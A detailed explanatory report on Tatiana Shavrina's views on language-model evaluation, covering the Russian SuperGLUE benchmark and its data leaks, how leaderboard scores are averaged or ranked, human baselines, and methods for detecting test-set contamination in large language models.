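# Tatiana Shavrina on LLM evaluation and benchmark contamination

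## Who is Tatiana Shavrina, and what happened to the benchmark she built?

Tatiana Shavrina is a computational linguist who works on large language models and the tests used to compare them. She studied linguistics at Moscow State University, worked on the Russian National Corpus, and in 2017 built the Taiga corpus, a text collection for machine learning on Russian. According to her personal site, she started a research post at the Russian bank Sber in 2018 and became a project director at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in 2021. She did her master's and doctoral studies at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow. In those years she led the teams behind ruGPT-3, a Russian text generator, mGPT, a similar model for 61 languages, and the benchmark Russian SuperGLUE. Later papers on the benchmark list her affiliation as SberDevices, a Sber subsidiary. UCL ELLIS's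 announcement for a March 2026 seminar, *Advancing Scientific Research with AI Research Agents*, lists her at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, where her team works on AI agents that speed up AI research.

This report draws her views on evaluation from three documents: a 2021 article in the Russian linguistics journal *Voprosy Jazykoznanija*, a 2021 paper with Valentin Malykh on how leaderboards combine scores, and her undated slide deck *LLM Evaluation*. The deck mentions OpenAI's o1 model, so it dates from September 2024 or later. Many of its slides relay other researchers' findings, so not every claim in it is hers. Russian SuperGLUE was also a collective work, with ten authors on the first paper.

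### The benchmark and its vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a metric for each and a rule for combining the scores, that researchers use to compare models. Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues (2020), in *RussianSuperGLUE*, built one for Russian on the pattern of SuperGLUE, an English benchmark from 2019. It has nine tasks in six groups:

- **Natural language inference.** In TERRa and RCB the model reads a passage and decides whether a second statement follows from it.
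- **Common sense.** PARus offers two explanations or consequences of an event, and the model picks the likelier. In RUSSE it decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.
- **Machine reading.** MuSeRC has questions that need several sentences of a text at once. RuCoS has news items with a name missing.
- **World knowledge.** DaNetQA pairs yes/no questions with paragraphs from Wikipedia.
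- **Diagnostics.** LiDiRus consists of 1,104 sentence pairs, translated from English, that sort a model's errors by linguistic phenomenon. Benchmarks usually leave such a diagnostic set out of the official average, but Russian SuperGLUE counts it.
- **Reasoning.** RWSD is a Russian version of the Winograd schema test, in which only knowledge of the world settles what a pronoun refers to.

One RWSD item reads, in translation: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." The model has to judge whether "it" means the suitcase. The answer is no, but would be yes if "small" replaced "large". Both nouns are masculine in Russian, so the pronoun's gender doesn't show which one it refers to.

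Developers train their models on the open part of the data and submit answers to test questions whose correct answers the organisers keep private. The site then ranks the models by score on a public leaderboard. The top entry was a human baseline, the score people get on the same tasks, based on the majority answer of three to five crowd workers per question. In the 2020 paper, people scored 0.802 and the best model, RuBERT, scored 0.546. By early May 2021, on a revised version of the data, people scored 0.811 and the best model scored 0.679. Each figure is a plain average over the nine tasks, a method that Shavrina and Malykh questioned in 2021.

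With a gap of 13 points, the benchmark could still rank models. A benchmark can lose this ability through saturation or contamination. Saturation occurs when the top models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Contamination, also called leakage, occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, so a high score may reflect memory.

### Her case for many tasks

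In her *Voprosy Jazykoznanija* article, Shavrina begins her argument for benchmarks with how quickly systems beat single tests. Her example is SQuAD, an English test in which a system answers a question by picking out a stretch of words from a given paragraph. Its main metric, F1, measures how much those words overlap with the answer that people marked. People scored 89.5, and the best system had already reached 93.0. Shavrina attributed this to the format, which let a system score well by matching fragments of text to one another without understanding them.

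According to Shavrina, any single test is easy to beat with enough data for it. A benchmark therefore needs many different kinds of tasks, a fixed split between training and test data so that all entrants work under the same conditions, and hidden test answers. This is a reasonable remedy for what happened to SQuAD, where one trick was enough. But it assumes that the other tasks won't have shortcuts of their own. A model could use a different shortcut on each of nine tasks and still appear broadly capable on a leaderboard. Hidden answers also protect a test only if its questions were not already in circulation with their answers.

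### The leak and the repair

The first sign of trouble appeared in the original paper's results on the RUSSE task. RuBERT scored 0.894 and people scored 0.747, so Shavrina and colleagues reported the task as solved at well above the human level. Later mBART, a multilingual model, reached almost 99%. Fenogenova, Shavrina and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for the high scores in *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1*. The team had made the RUSSE test set by converting one that was already public, and this had "possibly led to data leakage".

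They built a new test set of 18,892 items, dropping outdated and rare target words, adding others, and taking sentences dated 2020 from Wikinews and the news site Lenta.ru. People scored 80.5%, better than on the old items, while RuBERT fell to 72.6% and the best model on the leaderboard, a variant of RuBERT, scored 72.9%. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain the models' drop. A leak is the most likely cause, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the new sentences also come from different sources and models often lose accuracy when the kind of text changes.

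In the first version of DaNetQA, 80% of the answers were yes. A program that answered yes to everything would therefore have scored about the same as multilingual BERT, whose 0.79 the 2020 paper singled out as that model's best result. Fenogenova and colleagues enlarged the test from 295 questions to 805 and balanced the yes and no answers. People then scored 0.915, and no model in the published table scored above 0.657. The team also doubled the validation and test sets of RuCoS, added more than 300 training samples to MuSeRC, corrected errors in both, and rescored all the baselines.

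### What simple rules could do

The paper on version 1.1 appeared in 2022, but the new data were in use by the spring of 2021, when a group at HSE and the University of Oslo analyzed them. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how high a program could score without any machine learning. Because they used the new data, the weaknesses they found were still there after the repair.

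As native speakers, they went through each task's training data by hand and wrote down any regularities they saw. On some tasks, they also used a tool that picks out words more typical of one answer than another. They checked the regularities on the validation data and combined those that held into a chain of if-else statements. When no rule applied, the program guessed. Of the three ways of guessing they tried, giving the most common answer in the training and validation data worked best overall. They then submitted the results to the leaderboard.

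The rules are crude. In DaNetQA, the answer was no for every validation question that began with the Russian for "does it belong to". In MuSeRC, a candidate answer that shared no dictionary forms with the text was wrong 89% of the time. In RCB, a hypothesis of five to seven words was "neutral" 70% of the time. The table gives the scores that Iazykova and colleagues reported in May 2021. The "best model" column gives the best result any model got on each task, except in the last row, which gives the best single entry.

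| Task | Commonest answer only | Rules | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus (correlation; 0 = guessing) | 0.000 | 0.147 | 0.231 | 0.626 |
| RCB (accuracy) | 0.484 | 0.438 | 0.546 | 0.702 |
| PARus (accuracy) | 0.498 | 0.478 | 0.908 | 0.982 |
| MuSeRC (F1) | 0.000 | 0.671 | 0.941 | 0.806 |
| TERRa (accuracy) | 0.513 | 0.549 | 0.871 | 0.920 |
| RUSSE (accuracy) | 0.587 | 0.595 | 0.729 | 0.805 |
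| RWSD (accuracy) | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.840 |
| DaNetQA (accuracy) | 0.503 | 0.642 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| RuCoS (F1) | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.920 | 0.930 |
| Overall | 0.374 | 0.468 | 0.679 | 0.811 |

The rule-based entry scored 0.468 overall, level with the neural language model RuGPT3-Medium, ahead of the smaller RuGPT3 model (0.438) and not far behind multilingual BERT (0.495). Fenogenova and colleagues included it in the leaderboard they published with version 1.1, where it ranked eighth, counting the human baseline.

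The Winograd task, which the repair left unchanged, is the worst case. About 67% of its test answers are "false", compared with 51% in the training data, so a program that always answers "false" scores 0.669, or 103 of the 154 items. Six of the eight language models on the version 1.1 leaderboard have exactly that score. Iazykova and colleagues inferred that such models were repeating one label instead of resolving the pronouns, which is hard to doubt when so many different systems agree to the third decimal. In 2020, RuBERT and multilingual BERT each scored 0.675, or 104 items, only one more than the constant answer.

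Elsewhere the evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests. On PARus and RuCoS the rules did no better than guessing, or barely better, while the best models came close to human scores. Iazykova and colleagues granted that on these two tasks and on MuSeRC, large models do seem to pick up something about Russian. They also acknowledged having no direct proof that any model used their rules, but argued that this was the simplest explanation because researchers had found English models relying on similar cues. However, a model and a set of rules can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. Settling the matter would require comparing their answers item by item, which the group left for later work.

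The study shows that a score of about 0.47 on this benchmark is no evidence of understanding, since a few dozen if-else statements can reach it. In 2021 much of the leaderboard scored near that, though this doesn't show that the models understood nothing. The study also bears on Shavrina's case for variety, because the group found usable heuristics in most tasks by examining each one separately, rather than looking for one heuristic that would solve them all. They blamed the way people make such data, with crowd workers who naturally do the job in the easiest way they can. Adding more tasks made in the same way doesn't fix that, and hiding the test answers doesn't help much when the training data have the same regularities as the test.

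The top scores should also be read with some caution. According to Fenogenova and colleagues, the best Russian result had recently risen by 15% through what they called "simplistic ML-hackathon methods": combining several models, translating the data automatically, and training another classifier to weight the models on each task. These are legitimate ways to win a competition, but the higher score is weak evidence that any one model had got better at Russian.

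### Why a successor replaced it

Russian SuperGLUE went against the expectation of Fenogenova and colleagues that well-made, complex benchmarks would in time come out faster than developers could "hack" them. In the November 2023 talk *Benchmarking Transformer Language Models on Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Mikhailov (2023), one of the benchmark's authors, said the gap between people and the best model had fallen from 25.8 points at the start to 4.9. He also counted more than 2,000 private submissions. Developers learn something about the hidden answers from every scored submission, so part of that progress may be adjustment to the test itself, though nobody has measured how much.

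The following year, Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024) introduced *MERA*, a new Russian benchmark meant to replace it. The team included four of the ten people who had written the 2020 paper, but not Shavrina. They gave two main reasons for starting again. Models already did better than the average person on more and more of the old tasks, and only a few, such as RWSD, remained hard. The old tasks also left out much of what newer models could do, such as writing code or answering questions that need scientific expertise. The team was also concerned about format, because people now use language models by giving them instructions in plain words, and questions in the older style of test aren't written that way.

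MERA has 21 tasks covering ten skills, in fixed instruction formats. Its organisers keep the test answers private, forbid training on the benchmark's data, and check that results are reproducible before publishing them. MERA follows Shavrina's 2021 approach with stricter enforcement and reuses some of her tasks, including PARus, RCB and RWSD. Its version of RWSD has 260 test items instead of 154.

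## Do average scores and human baselines show that models beat people?

In May 2021, people ranked 16th on the leaderboard of GLUE, an English benchmark for language understanding, and third on the leaderboard of its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Models held the places above them. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) blamed this order on the arithmetic mean. They reported that people came first on both leaderboards when the results were averaged in other ways.

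They object that a plain average gives equal weight to very different tasks. SuperGLUE's Winograd test has 146 questions, while ReCoRD, a reading test, has 10,000. The data for RTE, a natural language inference task, date from 2005, while the data for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, date from 2019. Some tasks are harder than others, and some are more exposed to leaks. A plain average also hides how widely a model's scores vary. SuperGLUE's creators had settled on equal weights because they had no fair criterion for choosing others.

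### Three ways to average

For *n* task scores, the arithmetic mean is their sum divided by *n*. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of their product. The harmonic mean is *n* divided by the sum of their reciprocals (1/score). If all the scores are equal, the three means agree. The more the scores differ, the further the geometric mean falls below the arithmetic, and the harmonic mean falls further still. Two invented models on two tasks show the effect:

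| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70.0 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Model B | 70 | 68 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

Model A leads under the arithmetic mean and loses under the other two because of its one weak score.

Shavrina and Malykh called the arithmetic mean "simplistic yet incorrect" and argued that the harmonic mean is the right one for rates. That is true of speeds over equal distances. A car that covers the same distance at 30 and then 60 km/h averages 40 km/h, the harmonic mean, because it spends longer at the lower speed. But accuracy doesn't work this way. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right on one test and 50 of 100 on another has got 140 of 200 right, or 70%, which is the arithmetic mean. They also pointed to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. But a system can usually raise precision at the expense of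 recall, or the reverse, whereas doing better on one task need not mean doing worse on another.

The case for the geometric mean is stronger. Engineers use it to average computer speeds measured relative to a reference machine, because the choice of reference machine then can't change the ranking. Likewise, dividing every score by the human score on that task can change a ranking based on the arithmetic mean, but not one based on the geometric mean.

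None of the three formulas accounts for test size, age, difficulty or leaks, because each treats all the tasks alike. Correcting for these would require weights or better tests. Switching to a different mean only changes how much a low score lowers the average, and how much it should do so depends on what someone wants from a model.

### Which scores went into the averages

Microsoft's DeBERTa was the top model on both the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards. Using the geometric mean, Shavrina and Malykh scored people at 86.9 and DeBERTa at 86.2 on GLUE, and people at 88.7 and DeBERTa at 87.6 on SuperGLUE. They concluded that models had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

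These averages don't all cover the same tasks. On GLUE, the human average uses ten scores and DeBERTa's uses eleven. The extra score is DeBERTa's 53.2 on the diagnostic set, by far its lowest, and the paper's full table of GLUE results has no human score for that set. On SuperGLUE, the arithmetic means cover the eight official tasks, while the geometric and harmonic means also include two diagnostic sets. The table below compares people and DeBERTa on identical sets of scores, using averages recalculated for this report from the task scores that Shavrina and Malykh published. Each cell gives the human figure first and DeBERTa's second.

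| Scores included | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE without the diagnostic set (10) | 87.6 / 90.9 | 86.9 / 90.5 | 86.2 / 90.1 |
| GLUE with the diagnostic set (11) | 86.6 / 87.4 | 85.9 / 86.2 | 85.2 / 84.8 |
| SuperGLUE, official tasks (8) | 89.8 / 90.3 | 89.1 / 89.9 | 88.3 / 89.5 |
| SuperGLUE with both diagnostic sets (10) | 89.4 / 88.3 | 88.7 / 87.6 | 88.0 / 86.9 |

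On the ten GLUE scores available for both DeBERTa and people, DeBERTa leads by more than three points under all three means. It also leads under all three on SuperGLUE's official tasks. When the diagnostic sets are included, people lead on SuperGLUE under every mean, including the arithmetic mean that the paper set out to replace. The order on SuperGLUE in this comparison therefore depends on the choice of tasks, not the choice of mean.

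The formula matters only in the second row. That row depends on a human score of 76.6 for GLUE's diagnostic set, which appears in another of the paper's tables, where every result is divided by the human one. With that score included, people come first only by the harmonic mean. That other table puts DeBERTa's geometric mean at 1.004 times the human level, which contradicts the paper's claim that people come first by that measure. The 76.6 is also doubtful because it is identical to the human score on SuperGLUE's version of the test. DeBERTa scored 53.2 on one version and 66.7 on the other, so one version's score is a poor substitute for the other's.

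### Should the diagnostic sets count?

The SuperGLUE result can still be defended, though not on the paper's grounds. Ordinary benchmark tasks often contain regularities that let a model score well without the skill being tested, as Iazykova and colleagues found for Russian. A diagnostic set covers phenomena that may be rare in everyday data. If a benchmark is meant to measure general understanding of a language, it seems odd to leave out the test on which models do worst and people still do well.

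However, developers knew that the diagnostic sets did not affect their rank, so they had little reason to work on them. The main diagnostic score is also a correlation, on which guessing scores about zero. If the two possible answers were equally common and errors were evenly spread, a correlation of 0.667 would mean about 83% of answers were correct, not 66.7%. Averaging the correlation with accuracies therefore makes a model's weakness look larger than it would if the diagnostic score were a percentage of correct answers.

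The correlation is a bigger problem for the two alternative means. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, and the harmonic mean can't be calculated because that would require dividing by zero. On Russian SuperGLUE, which includes its diagnostic set in the average, a model that scored 0 there and 0.9 on the other eight tasks would have the same geometric mean as one that scored 0 on every task. Shavrina and Malykh acknowledged that zero and negative scores were an open problem. Their table for XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, lists the human score on sentence retrieval as 0.00001 because no human estimate existed. They evidently left this score out of the average, which was 93.2 and would have been about 1.7 with it included.

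Negative scores also occur in practice. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the top of the SuperGLUE leaderboard, where the leading model, Vega v2, scored −0.4 on the main diagnostic set and between 77 and 100 on everything else. The harmonic mean of its ten scores is about −4, and their geometric mean is not a real number.

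The same table shows that the 2021 conclusion is out of date. Averaged over all ten columns, including the diagnostic sets, another model, ST-MoE-32B, scores 90.9 and people score 90.8. The model is also a fraction of a point ahead under the other two means. These columns use only F1 where a task has two metrics, so they are not strictly comparable with the figures above. But by 2023 even the choice of tasks most favourable to people no longer gave them a clear lead.

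### What a human baseline measures

Shavrina and Malykh consider comparison with people essential to a reliable benchmark. They note that the human scores on different tasks came from very different procedures, but leave the problem outside the scope of their paper. Their observations about it hold up better than their argument about means.

XTREME, a benchmark covering 40 languages, is Shavrina and Malykh's clearest case. Its creators took human scores from the original datasets and applied them to languages in which nobody had measured human performance. For part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), they used an estimate of 97% based on a 2011 paper by Christopher Manning. They had no estimate for recognising names, the other task in the same group, so the human score of 97.0 for the whole group is just the part-of-speech estimate. Shavrina and Malykh objected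 that native speakers of different languages don't do equally well in practice. (Their conclusion directs this criticism at XGLUE, a benchmark covering 19 languages, apparently by mistake, since they say elsewhere that XGLUE has no human baseline.) People scored 12 points higher than the best model on XTREME. The size of that lead means little, though people might well have stayed ahead with a better baseline.

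The English baselines are uneven too. For GLUE's diagnostic set, six language researchers labelled 50 sentence pairs. For SuperGLUE, Declerck and colleagues traced where each human score came from:

- **WiC**, on word senses, used 300 of 1,400 test items and averaged the scores of individual annotators.
- **MultiRC**, a reading task, took the majority answer of four native speakers on 166 items, at an unknown rate of pay.
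- **RTE** took the majority of five answers on 500 of 3,000 items, from workers who had passed a qualifying test and earned $17 an hour.
- **ReCoRD** employed 2,257 crowd workers at an average of $3.60 an hour.
- **The other six tasks**, including both diagnostic sets, used 100 items each and the majority of five workers, who earned $23.75 an hour.

Models answered the full test sets, while the human sample for BoolQ was about 3% of the test. A score of 89 on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of roughly six points either way, which is larger than DeBERTa's 1.4-point lead over people on BoolQ. Its half-point overall lead on the official tasks is also too small to establish that it was better than people, whichever mean one uses.

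Differences in procedure can raise or lower the human scores. A majority vote of five annotators is often right when a single annotator is wrong, so most of the baselines reflect the performance of a small panel, while the WiC baseline reflects that of an average individual. Low pay may have lowered the scores. Declerck and colleagues suggested it as a reason for the large gap between people and models on ReCoRD but did not test this.

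Errors in the answer key may also lower human scores more than model scores. One BoolQ item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel an "effective and perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo, yet the official answer is yes. A careful reader would answer no and lose the point, while a model trained on data with the same quirks may still give the official answer.

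The result also depends on which people a model is compared with. Declerck and colleagues pointed out that Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, while researchers in language processing often estimate a human baseline only vaguely and then treat it as a settled standard. Beating crowd workers on a reading test is much easier than beating the best human readers.

Recent standards ask developers to disclose such details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also requires the test conditions, performance statistics and any important differences from the test given to the model. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Under these rules, SuperGLUE would have to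 report its 100-item samples beside the human scores, and XTREME would have to explain why some tasks had no human baseline. Such disclosure lets readers see when a model's lead over people is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

Practice has been slower to change. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps. Example questions and testing conditions were among the weaker areas across the industry. The problem extends beyond human baselines. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), a survey of benchmark flaws, cited evidence that most applications of AI benchmarks omit tests of statistical significance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed recommendations for AI evaluation more broadly and found that reporting and transparency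 were the most widely discussed themes.

### Ranking by votes instead of averages

Shavrina returned to the averaging problem in *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), an eight-author paper led by Mark Rofin and Vladislav Mikhailov. It borrowed from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. The method treats each task as a voter that ranks the systems by their scores, which avoids adding up correlations, accuracies and F1 scores as if they were the same unit. *What are the best Systems?*, a parallel proposal, also combined the rankings from each task.

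Rofin and colleagues proposed eight rules and illustrated them with four systems on five tasks. System A comes first on two tasks and last on the other three. B is first once, second three times and last once. C is never last, and D is first once and last once.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | A |
| Borda | Most points, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four places | B |
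| Dowdall | Most points, with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 | A and B tie |
| Threshold | Fewest last places, with ties settled by the next-worst places | C |
| Baldwin | Drops the system with the fewest Borda points and recounts until one is left | B |
| Condorcet | Beats each rival on more tasks than it loses; such a system may not exist | B |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins minus losses | B |
| Minimax | Smallest worst head-to-head defeat | B |

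They then applied the rules to real leaderboards. Among 30 systems on GLUE, people rose from 15th under the arithmetic mean to second under Plurality and Dowdall. Among 22 systems on SuperGLUE, people came first under Copeland, Plurality and Dowdall, and tied with a model under Minimax. Borda's ranking stayed close to the arithmetic mean's and left people outside GLUE's top seven. The geometric mean's ranking did too, and it kept the top seven in the same order as the arithmetic mean. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2021 claim that the geometric mean puts people first on GLUE, but it agrees with the recomputation above.

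Voting rules can therefore restore people to first place where switching to a different mean can't, but part of the gain comes from similar models splitting first places among themselves, as similar candidates split votes in an election. In the SuperGLUE table that Declerck and colleagues reproduced, models have the best score on six of the ten tasks and people on four. Four different models share those six wins, so people would win a Plurality vote.

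Ranks also discard the size of each gap. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) raised this objection for tests of optimisation algorithms, where neighbours in a ranking are one step apart however much their results differ. The same problem affects the SuperGLUE table, where people beat ST-MoE-32B on six tasks and lose on four, although the model's average is slightly higher. When only wins are counted, people's 93.6 to 93.5 win on RTE counts as much as the model's lead of almost eight points on MultiRC.

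Another drawback is that a new entry can change the order of two systems already on the leaderboard, which can't happen with an average. Rofin and colleagues built up the GLUE leaderboard one system at a time, in random order, and checked whether the first two systems changed places. Over 50 runs, this happened about eight times per run under Borda and about three times under Copeland. Plurality and Minimax left many systems tied.

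Copeland is the most useful of the rules for handling missing scores, the problem that spoiled the 2021 comparison. It compares systems in pairs and skips any task where either system has no score, instead of averaging over unequal sets of tasks. When the group deleted scores at random, Copeland's top seven changed least on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. On VALUE, a video-and-language benchmark with human scores for only 6 of its 11 tasks, people beat every model head to head on the tasks where both had scores.

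Rofin and colleagues acknowledged that there is no correct ranking to check the rules against, and recommended choosing a rule according to the user's needs. In their last experiment, they trained seven models on GLUE and ranked them on performance (weighted 0.4), computing requirements (0.3) and social bias (0.3). DeBERTa had the best average performance, but under the weighted Borda rule the top three were DistilBERT, a smaller model that needs less computing power, then ALBERT and BERT.

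## What does contamination do to claims about model abilities?

In her *LLM Evaluation* slides, Shavrina concludes that emergent properties of language models "cannot be stated reliably" because "everybody is training on tests (un)knowingly". An emergent ability is, roughly, one that a model has without being trained for it. Claims to have found one usually rest on test scores, which contamination can inflate.

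Shavrina's argument draws heavily on the work of Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing whom the deck cites three times. In *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers argued that nobody had shown that models have any ability beyond their training data, and that researchers had no method for showing it. Shavrina reaches nearly the same conclusion but puts more weight on leaked tests.

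### Four meanings of "emergent"

Shavrina compares four definitions. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, give the same four in the same order, with the same quotations. A leak affects each of them differently:

| An ability is emergent if... | Effect of a leak on the claim |
|---|---|
| the model has it without explicit training for it | Undermines it, because leaked examples are training |
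| the model learned it from its pretraining data | None, because learning from a leak also counts |
| larger models have it and smaller ones don't | Can produce a false case, because larger models memorise more |
| it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow | Can add to the jump, though the metric alone may explain it |

The last row takes some arithmetic to explain. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, scores 0.1%. At 90% per digit it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. Rogers and Luccioni found this explanation convincing and added that there were too few model sizes to call any jump sharp. They also reported that Jason Wei, who compiled a well-known list of emergent abilities, had replied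 that all-or-nothing metrics are often the ones that matter in real tasks.

Shavrina's conclusion is strongest under the first definition, which Rogers and Luccioni split into two readings. On one, the developers didn't know that the training data covered the ability. This is easy to satisfy and reflects their records more than the model. On the other, the data contained nothing that could have taught the ability. Outsiders can't check this when the data are secret. Rogers and Luccioni argued that even with open data, there was no method for tracing an output back to everything that might have supported it. This leaves the claim unproven but doesn't show that it is false.

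Later work has not settled on a meaning for "emergence". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some researchers use the word for anything a model picks up implicitly while learning to predict text. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, start from complexity science, where a property is emergent if a simpler, higher-level description can replace the detailed mechanisms beneath it. A test score can't show that by itself, whether or not the test leaked into the training data. Rogers (2025), in *Part 2. Facts on LLMs*, reported a survey of 220 language-processing researchers and doctoral students. Most of them took emergence to mean something like generalisation, and most did not believe in it.

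Shavrina also lists arguments in favour of emergence. One is that researchers had claimed 137 emergent abilities, from playing chess to handling Swahili proverbs. Some of these claims are weak. For example, Rogers and Luccioni noted that ChatGPT's chess moves look plausible but are often illegal, as one might expect from a model that had read many published games. Shavrina also argues that memorised examples can't explain how Gopher checks facts, how PaLM and LaMDA reason, or how T5 builds an information index. She gives no experiment on the slide to support this argument, which would otherwise be serious, and a model can learn from similar material without memorising any of it. She attributes the models' uneven quality to the people they imitate, some of whom answer better than others. With this she answers an objection to emergence but gives no evidence for it, since patchy memory would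 also produce uneven answers.

### The order test

Shavrina's case against emergence relies on three studies. The first, *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023), uses the fact that the order of questions in a test file is usually arbitrary. A model should therefore assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones only if it has memorised the file.

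The simple version of the test shuffles the questions *m* times and counts the shuffles, *k*, to which the model assigns a higher probability than the original order. The p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). If 4 of 99 shuffles have a higher probability than the original, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. If none do, it is 0.01, the lowest possible value with 99 shuffles.

To reach smaller p-values with less computation, Oren and colleagues cut the file into 50 blocks. For each block, they subtracted the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the original order, then tested whether the average difference across blocks was above zero. Suppose the differences average 6, with a standard deviation of 13. The standard error is 13/√50, or 1.84, so the average is 3.26 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.001.

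The detection method was tested on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text with test sets mixed in. It missed all three test sets inserted once. It caught every set inserted ten times or more, with p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, detection began to work at around four.

The test compares the probability a model assigns to the text of the problems in each order. Shavrina describes it as a comparison of how well the model solves them, and she infers from a positive result that the model relies on memorisation instead of generalisation. But because the test does not score any answers, a positive result shows that the model saw the file, not how many of its correct answers depended on having seen it.

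Her reading of the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, is even less accurate. Her slide says that ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was "definitely included in the Mistral training, and even 10+ times". The low p-value, 0.001, was for ARC-Easy. Oren and colleagues called it borderline and warned against reading their results as direct proof. They published p-values for 38 pairs of model and benchmark, and if all 38 pairs were uncontaminated and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one value that low would be nearly 4%. They also didn't estimate the number of copies. The "10+" seems to come from the experiment with the smaller model, where ten copies produced p-values millions of times lower.

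Their tests found little evidence of pervasive contamination in the models, which weakens the claim that "everybody" is affected. But the method detects only word-for-word copies of a file in its published order, so a model could pass after training on paraphrases or worked solutions.

Other groups have had mixed results with it. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied it to models with about 7 billion parameters and a stricter threshold of 0.001, and flagged several multilingual test sets in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) ran it on 14 models and four benchmarks with a threshold of 0.05 and flagged one pair, OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. At that threshold, 56 comparisons would produce about three false alarms on average, so a single flag is weak evidence.

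### Restoring a hidden wrong answer

The order test needs the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which many companies don't release. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) devised a test that needs only the model's replies. They showed the model a multiple-choice question and its correct answer, hid one wrong option and asked the model to fill it in. A knowledgeable model could work out a hidden correct answer, but many wrong options are possible, so reproducing the exact one suggests that the model has seen the question. They removed yes/no questions, mathematical symbols and questions whose options closely resembled one another.

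One item asked which option was not a nonstate actor threatening the United States. The correct answer was China, and ChatGPT correctly filled in the hidden option, "Drug traffickers". The table shows the share of exact matches on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions in academic and professional subjects.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
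| MMLU | 52% | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | 12% | 10% | 2% | 15% |

Shavrina's slide gives 52% for both GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4, but that figure applies only to ChatGPT. Her statement that MMLU had leaked to both models is a fair reading of the high numbers, though it is stronger than the paper's wording that MMLU "could potentially suffer from significant contamination". When Deng and colleagues deliberately trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose to nearly 100%. This shows that the method responds to a leak, but it doesn't show what a capable model would score without one.

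Her claim that TruthfulQA leaked to Mistral has weaker support. Mistral's 15% is only three points above ChatGPT's rate. In another version of the test, where the model had to restore a key word in the question, Mistral scored 9%, against 16% for ChatGPT, 17% for GPT-4 and 23% for Claude 2. If these results are evidence of a leak to Mistral, they are also evidence of leaks to the commercial models. As the slide states, Deng and colleagues did find substantial overlap between TruthfulQA and two public training corpora, the Pile and C4. They pointed out that much of TruthfulQA comes from web sources such as Wikipedia.

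Low scores are hard to interpret as well. When asked to fill in a missing wrong answer, several open models that Deng and colleagues tested kept giving the correct answer instead, so a model can fail because it misunderstands the task. Llama 2-13B scored 0% on this task with MMLU questions, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that Llama 2's developers had reported significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU.

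*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the same test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using three existing benchmarks and a set of newly generated questions as a rough control. All three models restored the hidden options far more often on the existing benchmarks. Prior exposure to those benchmarks is a plausible reason, although the new questions may also have wrong options that are harder to guess.

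### Translation in PaLM

The third study concerns PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that could translate without having been deliberately trained to. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched its training data for text that combined English with any of 44 other languages. They found that 1.4% of the training instances (documents or parts of documents) were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation, for a total of more than 30 million translation pairs.

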